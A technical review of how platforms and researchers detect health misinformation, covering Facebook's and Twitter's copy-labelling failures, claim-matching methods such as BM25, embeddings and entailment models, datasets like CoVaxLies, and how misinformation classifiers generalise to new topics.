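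Fifteen of the claims, with 275 posts, were about COVID-19 or vaccines. The two that Facebook labelled most thoroughly were about bacteria growing on face masks (29 of 44 posts labelled) and a supposed plan for forced vaccination (26 of 37). In other cases, very small edits were enough to avoid a label. Facebook had labelled a meme listing states without mask rules, but missed a version that replaced "WY" with "Wyoming". It also missed versions of another false image that were cropped or had a sticker added, although it had advertised SimSearchNet as able to find near-duplicates. Facebook did not explain these failures to CJR.

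The overall figure doesn't measure how often an image matcher misses copies, because the sample was not random, left out private posts and included links and differently worded text. The claim that President Trump had boarded his helicopter with a portable oxygen concentrator gives a cleaner test, because all 41 posts about it contained the same annotated images, a screenshot of the original tweet, or the tweet's text. Six days after the first fact-check, 65% of these posts had no label. Fact-checkers had to attach existing fact-checks by hand to new posts that had been missed. One organisation employed someone to do this, and another often spent a day a week on it.

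*Facebook's Algorithm* (August 2020), by the campaigning non-profit Avaaz, examined 174 items of health misinformation that fact-checkers had already refuted and found a warning on only 16%. Facebook's matcher could not have been expected to catch them all, because some of the fact-checkers were not Facebook partners and some had checked the same claim in a different post. The count also left out posts that Facebook had removed.

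One of Avaaz's cases comes closer to testing whether Facebook detected copies. Facebook had labelled an article that blamed vaccines for a global explosion of polio. Other websites republished it in full or in part, in six languages, and none of the versions Avaaz found on Facebook had a label. Avaaz estimated that these versions had 4.7 million views, compared with 3.7 million for the original. Both numbers are rough because Avaaz estimated views by multiplying likes, comments and shares by a ratio taken from videos.

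In October 2020 Avaaz published a larger count, covering politics as well as health, in *How Facebook's AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day* (2020). Among the 1,776 posts it examined, it found 738 unlabelled posts repeating claims that Facebook's partners had debunked, according to KPBS (2020), a US public broadcaster. Changing the background, cropping the image or retyping the caption was often enough to avoid a label. CNN (2020) reported that Facebook had labelled a false claim about postage for mail-in ballots when it appeared on a purple background but not on a blue one. Facebook replied that it was using AI to extend fact-checks to millions of duplicates and was working on similar posts, according to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures.

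Avaaz gave Facebook its evidence on the 738 posts on 1 October. Six days later, 4% had a label, 3% appeared to be gone and 93% were unchanged. Better image matching would not have helped with the unchanged posts, because Facebook already knew about them. Facebook either was slow to act or did not consider them close enough to the originals.

Avaaz's *Left Behind* (April 2021) followed seven false COVID-19 stories across languages. Of 51 copies and variants, 63% had no label. In one Spanish example, which falsely claimed that masks cause cancer, only one of 12 posts had a fact-check attached. But Avaaz included a story only if it could find both labelled and unlabelled versions, so some posts were certain to lack labels. The study shows that labels are applied unevenly across copies, but the 63% figure cannot be generalized to all health posts.

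Twitter's record on copied images was worse, though the evidence concerns the 2020 election, not health. Paudel and colleagues started from 50 misleading images in tweets that Twitter had labelled and found 10,387 images that matched them in both picture and words. Twitter had labelled only 521 (5%) of these. It had not disclosed how it applied labels to images, so it may have deliberately left some copies unlabelled.

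## Matching a reworded post to a claim already checked

A copy detector misses Post B ("Those measles shots made our kids autistic") because the post is not a copy of the meme. Claim matching instead compares the post's meaning with that of the checked claim. Most systems first pick out the claim in the post, then retrieve checked claims that might match it, rank these candidates more carefully, and decide whether the best one applies.

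### What counts as a match

*Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives a strict definition. Two claims match if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" therefore does not match the same sentence with Emmanuel Macron's name in place of Johnson's.

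By this standard, B does not quite match "The MMR vaccine causes autism", because B is about particular children, and the vaccine could in principle cause autism in others but not in them. B does imply the general claim, so evidence that the vaccine does not cause autism also refutes B. Evidence about these children alone would not refute the general claim. Full Fact accepts matches where the implication runs only one way for some tasks, and such a match is enough for a platform that wants to apply a verdict of "false".

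*Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which two claims match if the same fact-check can settle both. "The sky is blue" and "the sky is red" therefore match, and so do post E ("No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism") and the claim it denies. This definition suits a fact-checker who wants to find every post on a subject, but a platform that used it to decide which posts get a warning would also put one on E, which is accurate.

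### Retrieving and ranking candidates

Identifying a post's claim can require text from outside the post. Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2021), in *Automatic Detection of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation with Graph Link Prediction*, found that about 35% of the COVID-19 vaccine tweets they studied linked to another page. In one tweet, the user asked only who still wanted to be vaccinated. The claim, that the vaccine causes Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis), was in the title of the linked page, so the researchers added the titles of linked pages to the tweets.

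The system then has to find candidates quickly among thousands of checked claims. The usual way to compare words is BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. For each word w that the post shares with the text of a checked claim, it adds

idf(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / M))

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the claim's text, L is the length of that text, M is the average length in the archive, and k and b are constants that the operator sets. The fraction makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before, and it stops long texts from scoring highly just because they contain many words. The factor idf(w) gives more weight to rare words. If n of the N texts in the archive contain w, a common version is

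idf(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In an invented archive of 10,000 checked claims, 2,000 contain "vaccine" and 20 contain "autism". The inverse document frequency, ln(total claims / claims containing the word), is about 1.6 for "vaccine" and 6.2 for "autism".

Post B shares no word with "The MMR vaccine causes autism", so its BM25 score against that sentence is zero. The post will score higher if the archive also stores the fact-checker's article, which probably mentions measles and autistic children.

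Embeddings can find B without any shared words. The system computes the cosine between the post's embedding and that of each checked claim. If it has scaled every embedding to length 1 in advance, it only has to compute the top of the cosine fraction, which it can do very quickly for a whole archive.

BM25 and embeddings find partly different claims, so many systems run both and merge the two lists. Rashid, Baniya and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026*, score each candidate claim by adding up 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A candidate that is 10th in both lists scores 2/70, or 0.029. It ranks above one that is first in one list and 40th in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026.

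A slower model then reranks the best candidates by processing each one together with the post. For each post, Rashid and colleagues have an LLM rate the fit of 50 candidates from 0 to 10. The LLM can use the relationships between words in the two texts, whereas an embedding summarizes each text separately.

Researchers often measure ranking by success@k, which some papers call Hit@k:

success@k = posts with the right candidate in the first k places / all posts

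Suppose the right claim ranks 1st, 3rd, 1st and 8th for four posts and is missing for a fifth post. Then success@1 is 2/5, success@5 is 3/5 and success@10 is 4/5.

Rashid and colleagues report this measure after each step. Their system looked for the scientific paper that a post refers to without linking to it, rather than a fact-check, but the steps are the same. They tested it on 6,076 English posts and a pool of 10,000 papers.

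| Steps used | success@1 | success@5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.449 | 0.586 |
| Embeddings | 0.454 | 0.618 |
| Both lists merged | 0.492 | 0.659 |
| Both lists merged, then an LLM reranks | 0.580 | 0.736 |

The LLM made the largest difference. Replacing it with a smaller reranking model lowered success@5 slightly, to 0.651. But the whole test took about 11 hours on two graphics processors, or 6.5 seconds per post, which would be far too slow to run on every post on a large platform. Reranking also cannot recover a paper that the searches left out of the 50 candidates.

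### Deciding whether the claim applies

A high success@k means that when a matching claim exists, it is usually near the top of the list. The search also returns a list for posts that match no checked claim, such as a post about football, so the system needs a way to reject every candidate. The simplest way is to set a minimum similarity. The table shows this step for posts B to F, assuming that no earlier filter has discarded D as a personal story. The similarities are the invented ones used earlier, and the numbers in the last three columns are also invented.

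| Post | Words shared with the claim | Similarity | Entails | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: "Those measles shots made our kids autistic" | None | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| C: Post B in Spanish | None | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| D: "My nephew stopped talking a week after his jab" | None | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| E: "No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism" | the, MMR, vaccine, autism | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
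| F: "MMR can cause a fever" | MMR | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

No single similarity threshold can accept B and D while rejecting E and F, because D scores lower than both E and F. The threshold would have to be below 0.48 to accept D, so it would also accept F at 0.66 and E at 0.84. A threshold high enough to reject E accepts only B. A real model would produce different numbers, but this order is plausible, since E repeats the claim almost word for word and D never mentions autism.

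An entailment model instead estimates whether the first of two texts, if true, makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Entailment is the one-way relation that lets a verdict on the general claim carry over to B. A system that accepts a post when entailment is the most likely of the three answers would accept B and C and reject E and F. It would also reject D, since the story could be true without the vaccine causing autism. Accepting every post with an entailment score above 0.30 would add D without adding E or F, but on a real feed it would also accept other doubtful posts.

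How a model treats D depends on how strictly its makers define entailment. *Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models* (Choi and Ferrara, 2023) relies on everyday reasoning instead of strict logic. One example pairs a tweet in which someone says they just connected their newly vaccinated father to Bluetooth with the false claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. In a sample output, an LLM labelled this pair as entailment, but its explanation began with the point that vaccinated people do not emit such signals, which is irrelevant to whether the two texts match.

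Choi and Ferrara's data also show how often similarity alone misleads. For each of 1,225 false claims about COVID-19, they retrieved 1,000 tweets with BM25 and kept the one whose embedding was closest to the claim's. Annotators found that 65% of these tweets entailed the claim, 30% neither supported nor contradicted it, and 6% contradicted it. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) adds a verification step to its search for scientific papers because a source can be close in meaning to a claim without supporting it.

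A stance model, which should label E as rejecting the claim, is another way to keep it out.

An LLM can also make the final decision, but it may accept too many matches. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) measured how often LLMs reject retrieved fact-checks that do not apply to the post. For English, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, rejected between 57% and 88% of them, depending on the instructions, and did best when it reasoned step by step.

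### Full Fact's matcher

Full Fact uses claim matching to find newspapers and politicians that repeat claims it has already checked. In 2021 it compared 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences a day from online newspapers, parliamentary reports, broadcast transcripts and some social media. The fact-checks cover all subjects, not just health.

Corney describes the software in *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims*. It uses sentence embeddings, BM25 and entity recognition. Entity recognition identifies the names of people, places and organisations, which should help to distinguish a claim about Johnson from one about Macron. A small neural network combines these signals into a probability that the fact-check and the sentence match. Full Fact's supporters labelled thousands of possible pairs, and retraining the network on them improved its precision, though Corney does not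 say by how much. Staff see new matches in a daily digest and can ask for a correction.

The comparison produces 4 to 8 million pairs a day, and Full Fact expects only a few of them to match, so even a tiny error rate matters. If 10 out of 5 million pairs are real matches, and the software finds all 10 but wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 of the others, it produces 50 false alarms and its precision is 10/60, or about 0.17. A person can look through 60 suggestions in a morning, but a platform that labelled all 60 automatically would be wrong about 50 of them.

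Comparing posts with only recent fact-checks reduces the number of pairs, but the system can then presumably miss an old claim, such as the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, unless someone has checked it again recently.

### CoVaxLies and its list of misconceptions

Weinzierl and Harabagiu built the CoVaxLies dataset around a fixed list of misconceptions about COVID-19 vaccines. The 2021 version had 17, which they took from Wikipedia and the myth pages of hospitals and health sites. One was that the vaccine can cause autism.

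Researchers searched 753,017 tweets for each misconception, once with BM25 and once with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words. Language experts then reviewed the 7,246 retrieved tweets and judged that 47.7% of those found by BM25 discussed the misconception, compared with 31.5% of those found by BERTScore.

BM25's advantage over BERTScore depends heavily on how the researchers collected the test tweets. On the full collection, BM25 by itself reached an F1 of 0.51 as a matcher and BERTScore only 0.17. When Weinzierl and Harabagiu kept only the tweets that BERTScore had retrieved, BERTScore scored higher, with 0.42 against 0.30. The test excludes tweets that neither method retrieved, so the recall of any system tested on CoVaxLies is probably too high.

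Their best matcher is trained on example tweets. It gives each tweet and each misconception an embedding, trained so that a scoring formula links tweets that discuss the same misconception. It then scores a new tweet against the average embedding of the known tweets for each misconception. It had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that took the tweet and the misconception together as input.

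F1 varied widely between claims. It was 0.97 for Bell's palsy and 0.94 for autism, but zero for the vague claim that the vaccine can increase the risk of other illnesses, for which the system had only two example tweets. The system missed a tweet that called the vaccine "a one way ticket to cancer and dementia" because, according to Weinzierl and Harabagiu, it did not recognise cancer and dementia as illnesses.

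The 2021 version counted a tweet as a match whether it spread a misconception or denied it. Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2022), in *VaccineLies*, expanded the list to 48 misconceptions and labelled each tweet author's stance. Of the 7,152 tweets that discussed a listed misconception, 3,720 accepted it, 2,194 rejected it and 1,238 took no position, so posts like Post E are very common. A system that treated every match as misinformation would be wrong about 48% of these tweets.

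A model based on BERT, an older language model, scored an F1 of 0.91 at finding tweets that discussed a misconception. A second model scored an F1 of 0.86 at identifying tweets that accepted the misconception and 0.81 at identifying those that rejected it. Its precision for acceptance was 0.815, so nearly one in five tweets it labelled as accepting a misconception did not accept it.

Weinzierl and Harabagiu also tested whether the matcher could handle a new vaccine, by training it only on tweets about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine and testing it on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The result is no evidence that the matcher can recognise misconceptions about a vaccine it was not trained on, because a program that accepted every pair would get about the same scores. Recall was 1.00, and precision was 0.58, close to the share of tweets in the collection that discussed a listed misconception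 (59%). Together these give an F1 of 0.735, which they call competitive. Stance detection transferred better to the new vaccine, with macro-F1 falling from 0.83 to 0.73, although the model then found only 55% of the rejections.

### Results from 2020 to 2026

According to Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, Shaar and colleagues defined the task in 2020 and released the first dataset for it. They used BM25 and the cosine similarity of embeddings, and part of their data came from political debates and speeches that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. Also in 2020, CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, asked teams to match 1,197 tweets to 10,375 fact-checks from Snopes, another American site. The organisers had taken the tweets from the fact-checks, so every tweet had at least one match. The competition therefore tested how well systems rank claims, but not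 whether they can reject a post that has no match.

These datasets were small. In *CrowdChecked*, Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues (2022) collected 330,000 pairs of tweets and fact-checks by finding tweets to which other users had replied with a link to a fact-check. The pairs are noisy because people sometimes post the wrong link, but a system trained on them beat the best earlier result on the 2021 CheckThat! test by two points. None of this work was specific to health.

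*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) still lists the retrieval of earlier fact-checks as a step in the process, but the lab's three tasks for 2026 no longer test it. SemEval-2025 Task 7 tested it across languages, using the multilingual MultiClaim dataset. The nearest English result from CheckThat! in 2026 is for finding scientific papers. Rashid and colleagues came 11th out of 37 teams in that task with the system described above.

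Since 2023, researchers have also tested LLMs that decide whether a given post and claim match. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025), one LLM writes the instructions for another. *Angry but Accurate* (Choi and Ferrara, 2026) uses a smaller entailment model trained partly on tweets written by GPT-4o. The table compares the best result from each study with the best result for CoVaxLies.

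| Year | Test data | Health claims? | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CoVaxLies, 48 misconceptions | Yes | BERT, first trained on HPV tweets | F1 0.917 for matching, macro-F1 0.836 for stance |
| 2023 | 1,225 pairs of tweets and COVID-19 claims | Yes | GPT-3.5 Turbo with extra training | Accuracy 0.78, precision 0.66, recall 0.67 |
| January 2025 | 1,000 pairs of tweets and Snopes claims | No, all subjects | Gemini 1.5 Flash | F1 0.972 |
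| October 2025 | The same 1,000 pairs | No, all subjects | Mistral 7B with instructions written by Llama 3 8B | F1 0.969 |
| 2026 | Pairs about COVID-19 | Yes | DeBERTa with extra training | Macro-F1 0.805, accuracy 0.828 |

The Snopes test of general claims is much easier, so the table doesn't show that matching is nearly solved for those claims and harder for health. Half of the Snopes pairs are real matches, and Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga made the other half by pairing each tweet with a claim that belonged to a different tweet. A tweet about vaccines might be paired with a claim about speed cameras, and only rarely with one as close as F is to the MMR claim. Contradictory pairs also count as matches. In the October study, LLMs lost points for refusing to match a statement that "Friends" would stay on Netflix through 2019 with one that it would leave after 2018, although refusing would have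 been right for a platform that applies labels.

The same test understates how well simple similarity works. Two systems that used only a cosine threshold had F1 scores of about 0.77. But Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga set the threshold at the median similarity of the matching pairs in a separate validation set, so it rejected half of the true matches in that set. A lower threshold would probably have narrowed the gap with the LLMs.

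The wording of the instruction also greatly affects how well small LLMs perform. Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 0.36 with one instruction and 0.92 with another. With the first, it tended to judge whether the claims were true instead of whether they matched.

Choi and Ferrara's 2023 test is closer to real matching, because every tweet in it is the nearest one to its claim and the model must decide whether the tweet asserts or contradicts that claim. A program that always answered "entailment", meaning that the tweet asserts the claim, would be right 65% of the time. Without extra training, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B did barely better, reaching at best 67% and 69%. Training on tweets that GPT-4 had written to support, contradict or sidestep the claims raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy to 78%.

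Choi and Ferrara's result (2026) is the most useful of these for health posts. Their model's F1 was 0.78 for entailment, 0.75 for contradiction and 0.89 for neutral pairs. They then applied it to 15,374 false claims about COVID-19, each paired with its 100 best BM25 matches. After removing duplicates, neutral tweets and tweets that supported one claim while opposing another, they had 195,922 tweets that supported a false claim and 68,815 that opposed one. About a quarter of the tweets that took a side opposed the false claim, compared with 37% in CoVaxLies.

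The best LLMs available in late 2026 are far stronger than any in the table and would probably score higher on the same data. But a higher score on the Snopes pairs would mean little, because those pairs are too easy.

### Claims that nobody has checked

Even a perfect matcher will miss a false claim that no fact-checker or health authority has examined. There can be few usable verdicts on a given subject. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) searched Google's fact-check database for English items from 2011 to 2021 containing the word "cancer" and was left with 81 distinct false claims. A search for particular tumours or treatments would have found more, but 81 is still few for eleven years of rumours about cancer.

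The usual reply is that a short list may be enough because a few claims account for most of the false posts. Some evidence supports this. Facebook's 50 million warnings in April 2020 were based on only about 7,500 fact-checking articles, although most of the warnings came from finding copies. KFF also found that two thirds of American adults have heard the claim about MMR and autism, which fits the idea that some claims are extremely widespread.

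CoVaxLies is evidence against relying on official lists alone. Weinzierl and Harabagiu started with 17 misconceptions from Wikipedia and the health sites. To find more, they searched Twitter with questions from vaccine confidence surveys, and experts read the top results. This search found 38 misconceptions, 31 of which were not on the original list. Some of the new ones, such as the idea that a strong immune system is all you need, are so broad that a fact-checker might not have thought to check them.

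Claims can also resemble each other without being the same. Misconceptions about the HPV vaccine fell under the same nine themes as those about COVID-19 vaccines, plus one more, but the specific claims were very different. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, found a similar pattern in 4,874 community notes, all rated helpful, on health posts. The errors that the notes corrected clustered into a few types, such as treating a coincidence as a cause. Post D and a post that blames a new filling for a headache both make this error, but a verdict on one cannot be applied to the other. Repeated types of error can help people write corrections faster, but they do not help a matcher, which has to find the same claim.

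None of these studies measured what share of false health posts a list of checked claims would cover. CoVaxLies includes at most a few hundred tweets per misconception and Choi and Ferrara's 2026 dataset at most 100 per claim, so neither can show whether a few claims account for most false posts. To measure the share, someone would have to draw a random sample of health posts, identify the false ones and count how many repeat a checked claim. The share is probably high for childhood vaccines, where the main claims are decades old, and low in the first weeks of a new outbreak, when fact-checkers have had little time to publish.

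## Classifiers that judge a post directly, and how they fare on new topics and wording

Unlike a claim matcher, a classifier can assess a false claim that nobody has checked, because it learns from labelled posts in general and needs no verdict on that particular claim. Published scores for such classifiers are often above 95%, but most come from test posts that closely resemble the training posts. Scores on unfamiliar posts are usually much lower.

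### Three ways to judge a post

The simplest design is a linear model on weighted word counts. The program counts how often each word occurs in a post and multiplies the count by the word's inverse document frequency, the factor that makes rare words count for more in BM25. This scheme, known as TF-IDF, gives one number x for each word. Training then assigns each word a weight w, and the post's score is

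score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where b is a constant. The program flags the post if the score is above zero. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both use this formula but choose the weights differently. Logistic regression makes the training labels as probable as possible, while an SVM leaves the widest possible gap between the two categories.

With invented numbers, such a model might score post B ("Those measles shots made our kids autistic") and post D ("My nephew stopped talking a week after his jab") like this:

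| | Post B | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Words that raise the score | "autistic" +1.2, "shots" +0.5 | "jab" +0.4 |
| Words that lower it | "measles" −0.3 | "week" −0.3 |
| All other words | +0.1 | 0 |
| Score | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The model flags B, mostly because "autistic" was common in its false training posts, but does not flag D. It only adds up scores for individual words, so B would get the same score with its words in any order. Counting pairs of neighbouring words captures a little of the word order. Counting short runs of letters links related words. "Autism" and "autistic" share the run "autis", so training posts that contain one also affect the score of posts that contain the other.

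A fine-tuned language model already has some knowledge of language before it sees a labelled post. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learnt by filling in missing words in a large collection of text. It gives every word in a post an embedding and recalculates it several times, each time mixing in information from the other words. "Shots" in post B therefore ends up with a different embedding from "shots" in a post about basketball. BERT also puts a marker at the start of the text, and the marker's final embedding h stands for the whole post. To make a classifier, researchers add a layer that turns h into a probability for each category:

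p = softmax(Wh + c)

The softmax function turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. Fine-tuning adjusts W, c and some or all of BERT's own parameters to reduce −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct category. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

Such a model can recognise that B blames a vaccine for autism even if the training posts used other words. It might also flag D if annotators labelled similar stories as misinformation. But it doesn't look anything up, and it can learn the same shortcuts as a simpler model, such as flagging every post about vaccines.

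An operator can describe the task to an LLM in words, perhaps with a few examples, instead of training it on labelled posts. The LLM's training text will include many accounts of the research on MMR and autism, which it can use to restate B as a general claim and reject it. In D, it can identify the suggestion that the injection caused the boy's silence, and explain that one event following another is weak evidence of a cause. The operator has to specify whether the LLM should judge D's literal words or what they imply.

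The operator can also give the LLM evidence. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, describe a system that rewrites a claim as a query for PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The software fetches titles and abstracts, ranks them by relevance to the claim and adds the top results to the LLM's instructions. The LLM then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unaddressed by the evidence. For B, a good search would find the large studies of MMR and autism. Taken literally, D should be labeled "unaddressed", since no paper reports on this nephew. A search on children who stop talking might also return papers on speech disorders unrelated to vaccines.

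### High scores on COVID19-FNIR and CONSTRAINT

In October 2026, Sikosana compared three simpler models with five small neural networks on COVID19-FNIR and CONSTRAINT, after removing exact duplicates. The networks are trained from scratch, learning their word embeddings only from the training posts. One detects telling phrases of three to five words, two process the post word by word while retaining information about the other words, and two combine these methods. An ensemble averages the probabilities from all five.

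| Model | Macro-F1 on COVID19-FNIR | Macro-F1 on CONSTRAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.997 | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.985 | 0.924 |
| Best single neural network | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.996 | 0.927 |

On COVID19-FNIR, the ensemble and the SVM each got about four of the 1,088 test posts wrong. On CONSTRAINT, the SVM got about 91 of 2,140 wrong and the ensemble about 155. The SVM may have done better partly because Sikosana fitted it to the training and validation posts together, which gave it a third more data than the networks had. The comparison also leaves out BERT and other pretrained models. Still, these results are no evidence that a more complex design is safer, since the network that did best on COVID19-FNIR came fourth of five on CONSTRAINT.

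Pretrained models also score highly on these datasets. Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on the two datasets combined and reached 98% accuracy. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, added 27 measures of style and persuasion to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These included the shares of capital letters and exclamation marks, and the use of words such as "urgent" and "immediately". The model's accuracy was 97.8% on CONSTRAINT and 99.3% on COVID19-FNIR, but only 80.4% on a set of tweets about monkeypox.

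All three scores are within-dataset, so the training and test posts came from the same collection. The 0.804 for monkeypox therefore shows that those tweets were harder to classify, but it does not measure how a classifier trained on COVID-19 would perform on monkeypox. Sikosana and colleagues also mention another team's BERT classifier, PoxVerifi, which reached about 96% on 225 monkeypox claims, 16 points higher than the score on the monkeypox tweets. Of those claims, 170 were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have been right 76% of the time.

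High within-dataset scores are poor evidence that a program can recognise a falsehood, because in both datasets it can often rely on the style of the source. Telling "MMR can cause a fever" from "MMR can cause autism" takes medical knowledge, but telling an official case count from a rumour about a celebrity does not. The linear SVM's success fits this explanation, since it learns only which words and letters went with which label. Sikosana also points out that removing exact duplicates leaves reworded copies in place.

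A larger and more varied collection can have the same weakness. In *Classifying and fact-checking health-related information about COVID-19 on Twitter/X*, Sharifpoor, Okhovati and colleagues (2025) pooled seven datasets, and their best network was right about 90% of the time. But one dataset supplied 4,112 false items and no true ones, and two others supplied only true items. To get more true examples, they added tweets whose cosine similarity to a trustworthy tweet was above 0.3. Similar texts can contradict each other, as post E ("No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism") and the meme do, so this step may have put false tweets in the trustworthy class.

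In one test, Malek and colleagues ran their BERT classifier on 500 pieces of misinformation written by AI. It caught 485, a recall of 97%, compared with 473 for an earlier model. Because the test used only false posts, a program that flagged everything would have caught all 500. The result would mean more if the test had included true texts written by the same AI.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

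A transfer test is closer to what a platform needs. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, topic or period and test it on another without further training. In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021), the best score on CONSTRAINT was a weighted F1 of 98.13 out of 100. (Weighted F1 averages the categories' F1 scores in proportion to their size.) On Tweets-19, another set of COVID-19 posts, the same approach scored 38.18 at best. Removing training examples that seemed to hurt performance raised this to 54.33, though with a trade-off. Both datasets cover the same disease in the same language, so the classifiers had apparently learnt much more about CONSTRAINT itself than about COVID-19 misinformation in general.

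In *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023) trained a separate BERT classifier on each of four COVID-19 datasets. They tested each classifier on the other three datasets and on a fifth that had too few false posts to train on. Three of the classifiers had F1 scores for misinformation between 69 and 90 on test posts from their own datasets, but none scored above 53 on any other dataset.

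The classifier trained on CoAID seemed to do better, with an F1 of 91.2 on its own data and up to 76.5 on other datasets. But F1 depends on how common misinformation is in the test data. If a share s of the posts are misinformation, a program that flags every post has a precision of s and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2s / (1 + s). The last column of this table applies that formula to the datasets.

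| Test data | Share that is misinformation | F1 of the classifier trained on CoAID | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID itself | 74% | 91.2 | 85 |
| News and tweets, January to April 2020 | 66% | 76.5 | 80 |
| Tweets, January to May 2020 | 30% | 47.3 | 46 |
| Tweets, March to June 2020 | 18% | 29.6 | 30 |
| Tweets, January 2020 to March 2021 | 6% | 11.5 | 10 |

By this measure, the classifier did no better on the other four datasets than a program that flagged every post. The version of CoAID used to train it was about three-quarters misinformation, which may have made it flag posts too readily.

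Yoo and KhudaBukhsh also counted false alarms without labelling any comments. They ran the classifiers on a million YouTube comments written before 12 December 2019 on videos from four American news channels. Nobody could have spread misinformation about COVID-19 before the disease appeared, so they counted every flag as an error. The CoAID classifier flagged 62.2% of the comments, and the other three flagged 18.3%, 7.6% and 1.7%.

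Even the classifier with the lowest figure flagged 1.7% of the early comments and 2.0% of comments from after the outbreak began. Because these rates are so close, most of its later flags were probably false alarms too.

To reduce these false alarms, the researchers trained BERT on all five datasets plus the 500 early comments it had most confidently classed as misinformation, relabelled as harmless. The share of early comments it flagged fell from 14.3% to 1.7% after one round and to 0.2% after a second round of 500. Weighted F1 on a mixed test set rose from 87.7 to 95.2. About four-fifths of that test set was YouTube comments from the same channels, so the gain mainly shows that the classifier had learnt not to flag ordinary YouTube comments. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier could recognise a new false claim.

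The method also depends on the disease being new. When Yoo and KhudaBukhsh read 200 of the added comments, they found two that made false claims about other diseases, including one that linked the flu shot to Bill Gates and population control. Labelling these as harmless may do little damage in a classifier for COVID-19 alone, but a classifier for all health claims trained this way could learn to label a 2015 comment blaming the MMR vaccine for autism as harmless.

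### New claims, later periods and familiar sources

When a classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on another, the labelling rules, the platform and the mix of posts can all change along with the claims. *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021) describes a cleaner experiment, in which classifiers sorted 1,722 tweets about COVID-19 into misinformation, debunks and everything else. In one version the researchers split the tweets into training and test sets at random. In the other they kept all the tweets about a claim in the same set, so no test claim appeared in training.

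| BERT's result | Random split | Unseen claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.789 | 0.648 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.771 | 0.609 |
| F1 for misinformation | 0.803 | 0.672 |
| F1 for debunks | 0.709 | 0.487 |

Macro-F1 fell by 16 points even though the disease, platform and annotators stayed the same. This drop is probably the best estimate here of how much unfamiliar claims alone lower performance. Another version of BERT received the text of the matching fact-checked claim along with each tweet, and its macro-F1 still fell from 0.787 to 0.595.

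The effect of time is less regular. *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (2020) tested classifiers that judge a post's attitude to vaccines, not whether the post is true. The researchers trained each one on 1,600 examples spread over 360 days and tested it on later periods. Newly trained models usually had a macro-F1 of about 0.50, with a peak in autumn 2019 and an abrupt fall in January 2020. Older models also recovered to their original scores in autumn 2019, and some exceeded them by 5%. A classifier's age is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, because the topics people are posting about can matter more. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, covered 25 months of COVID-19 misinformation and found that even a simple method of accounting for time significantly improved accuracy.

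Some classifiers work well on new topics. In *Yesterday's News* (2024), models for judging news articles did no worse on articles about COVID-19, an event missing from their training data. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) reports similar results for BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, which sorted life-science texts into four classes. Its F1 for the scientific class was 0.98 on the standard test set and 0.99 on one that included three new topics. But the new texts came from familiar sources, and the models in *Yesterday's News* did worse on publishers they had never seen. A classifier that recognises how a publisher writes would cope with a new topic from that publisher, but it would be much less useful on posts by unfamiliar authors, where most rumours circulate.

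Verma found that pretraining does not prevent classifiers of general news from doing worse on new topics. DistilBERT matched or beat a linear model on articles from the same collection and on later articles, but its scores fell more than the linear model's when the topics changed. Its validation scores were highest in the same case where its test scores were lowest, so a developer who relied on validation would have picked the wrong model.

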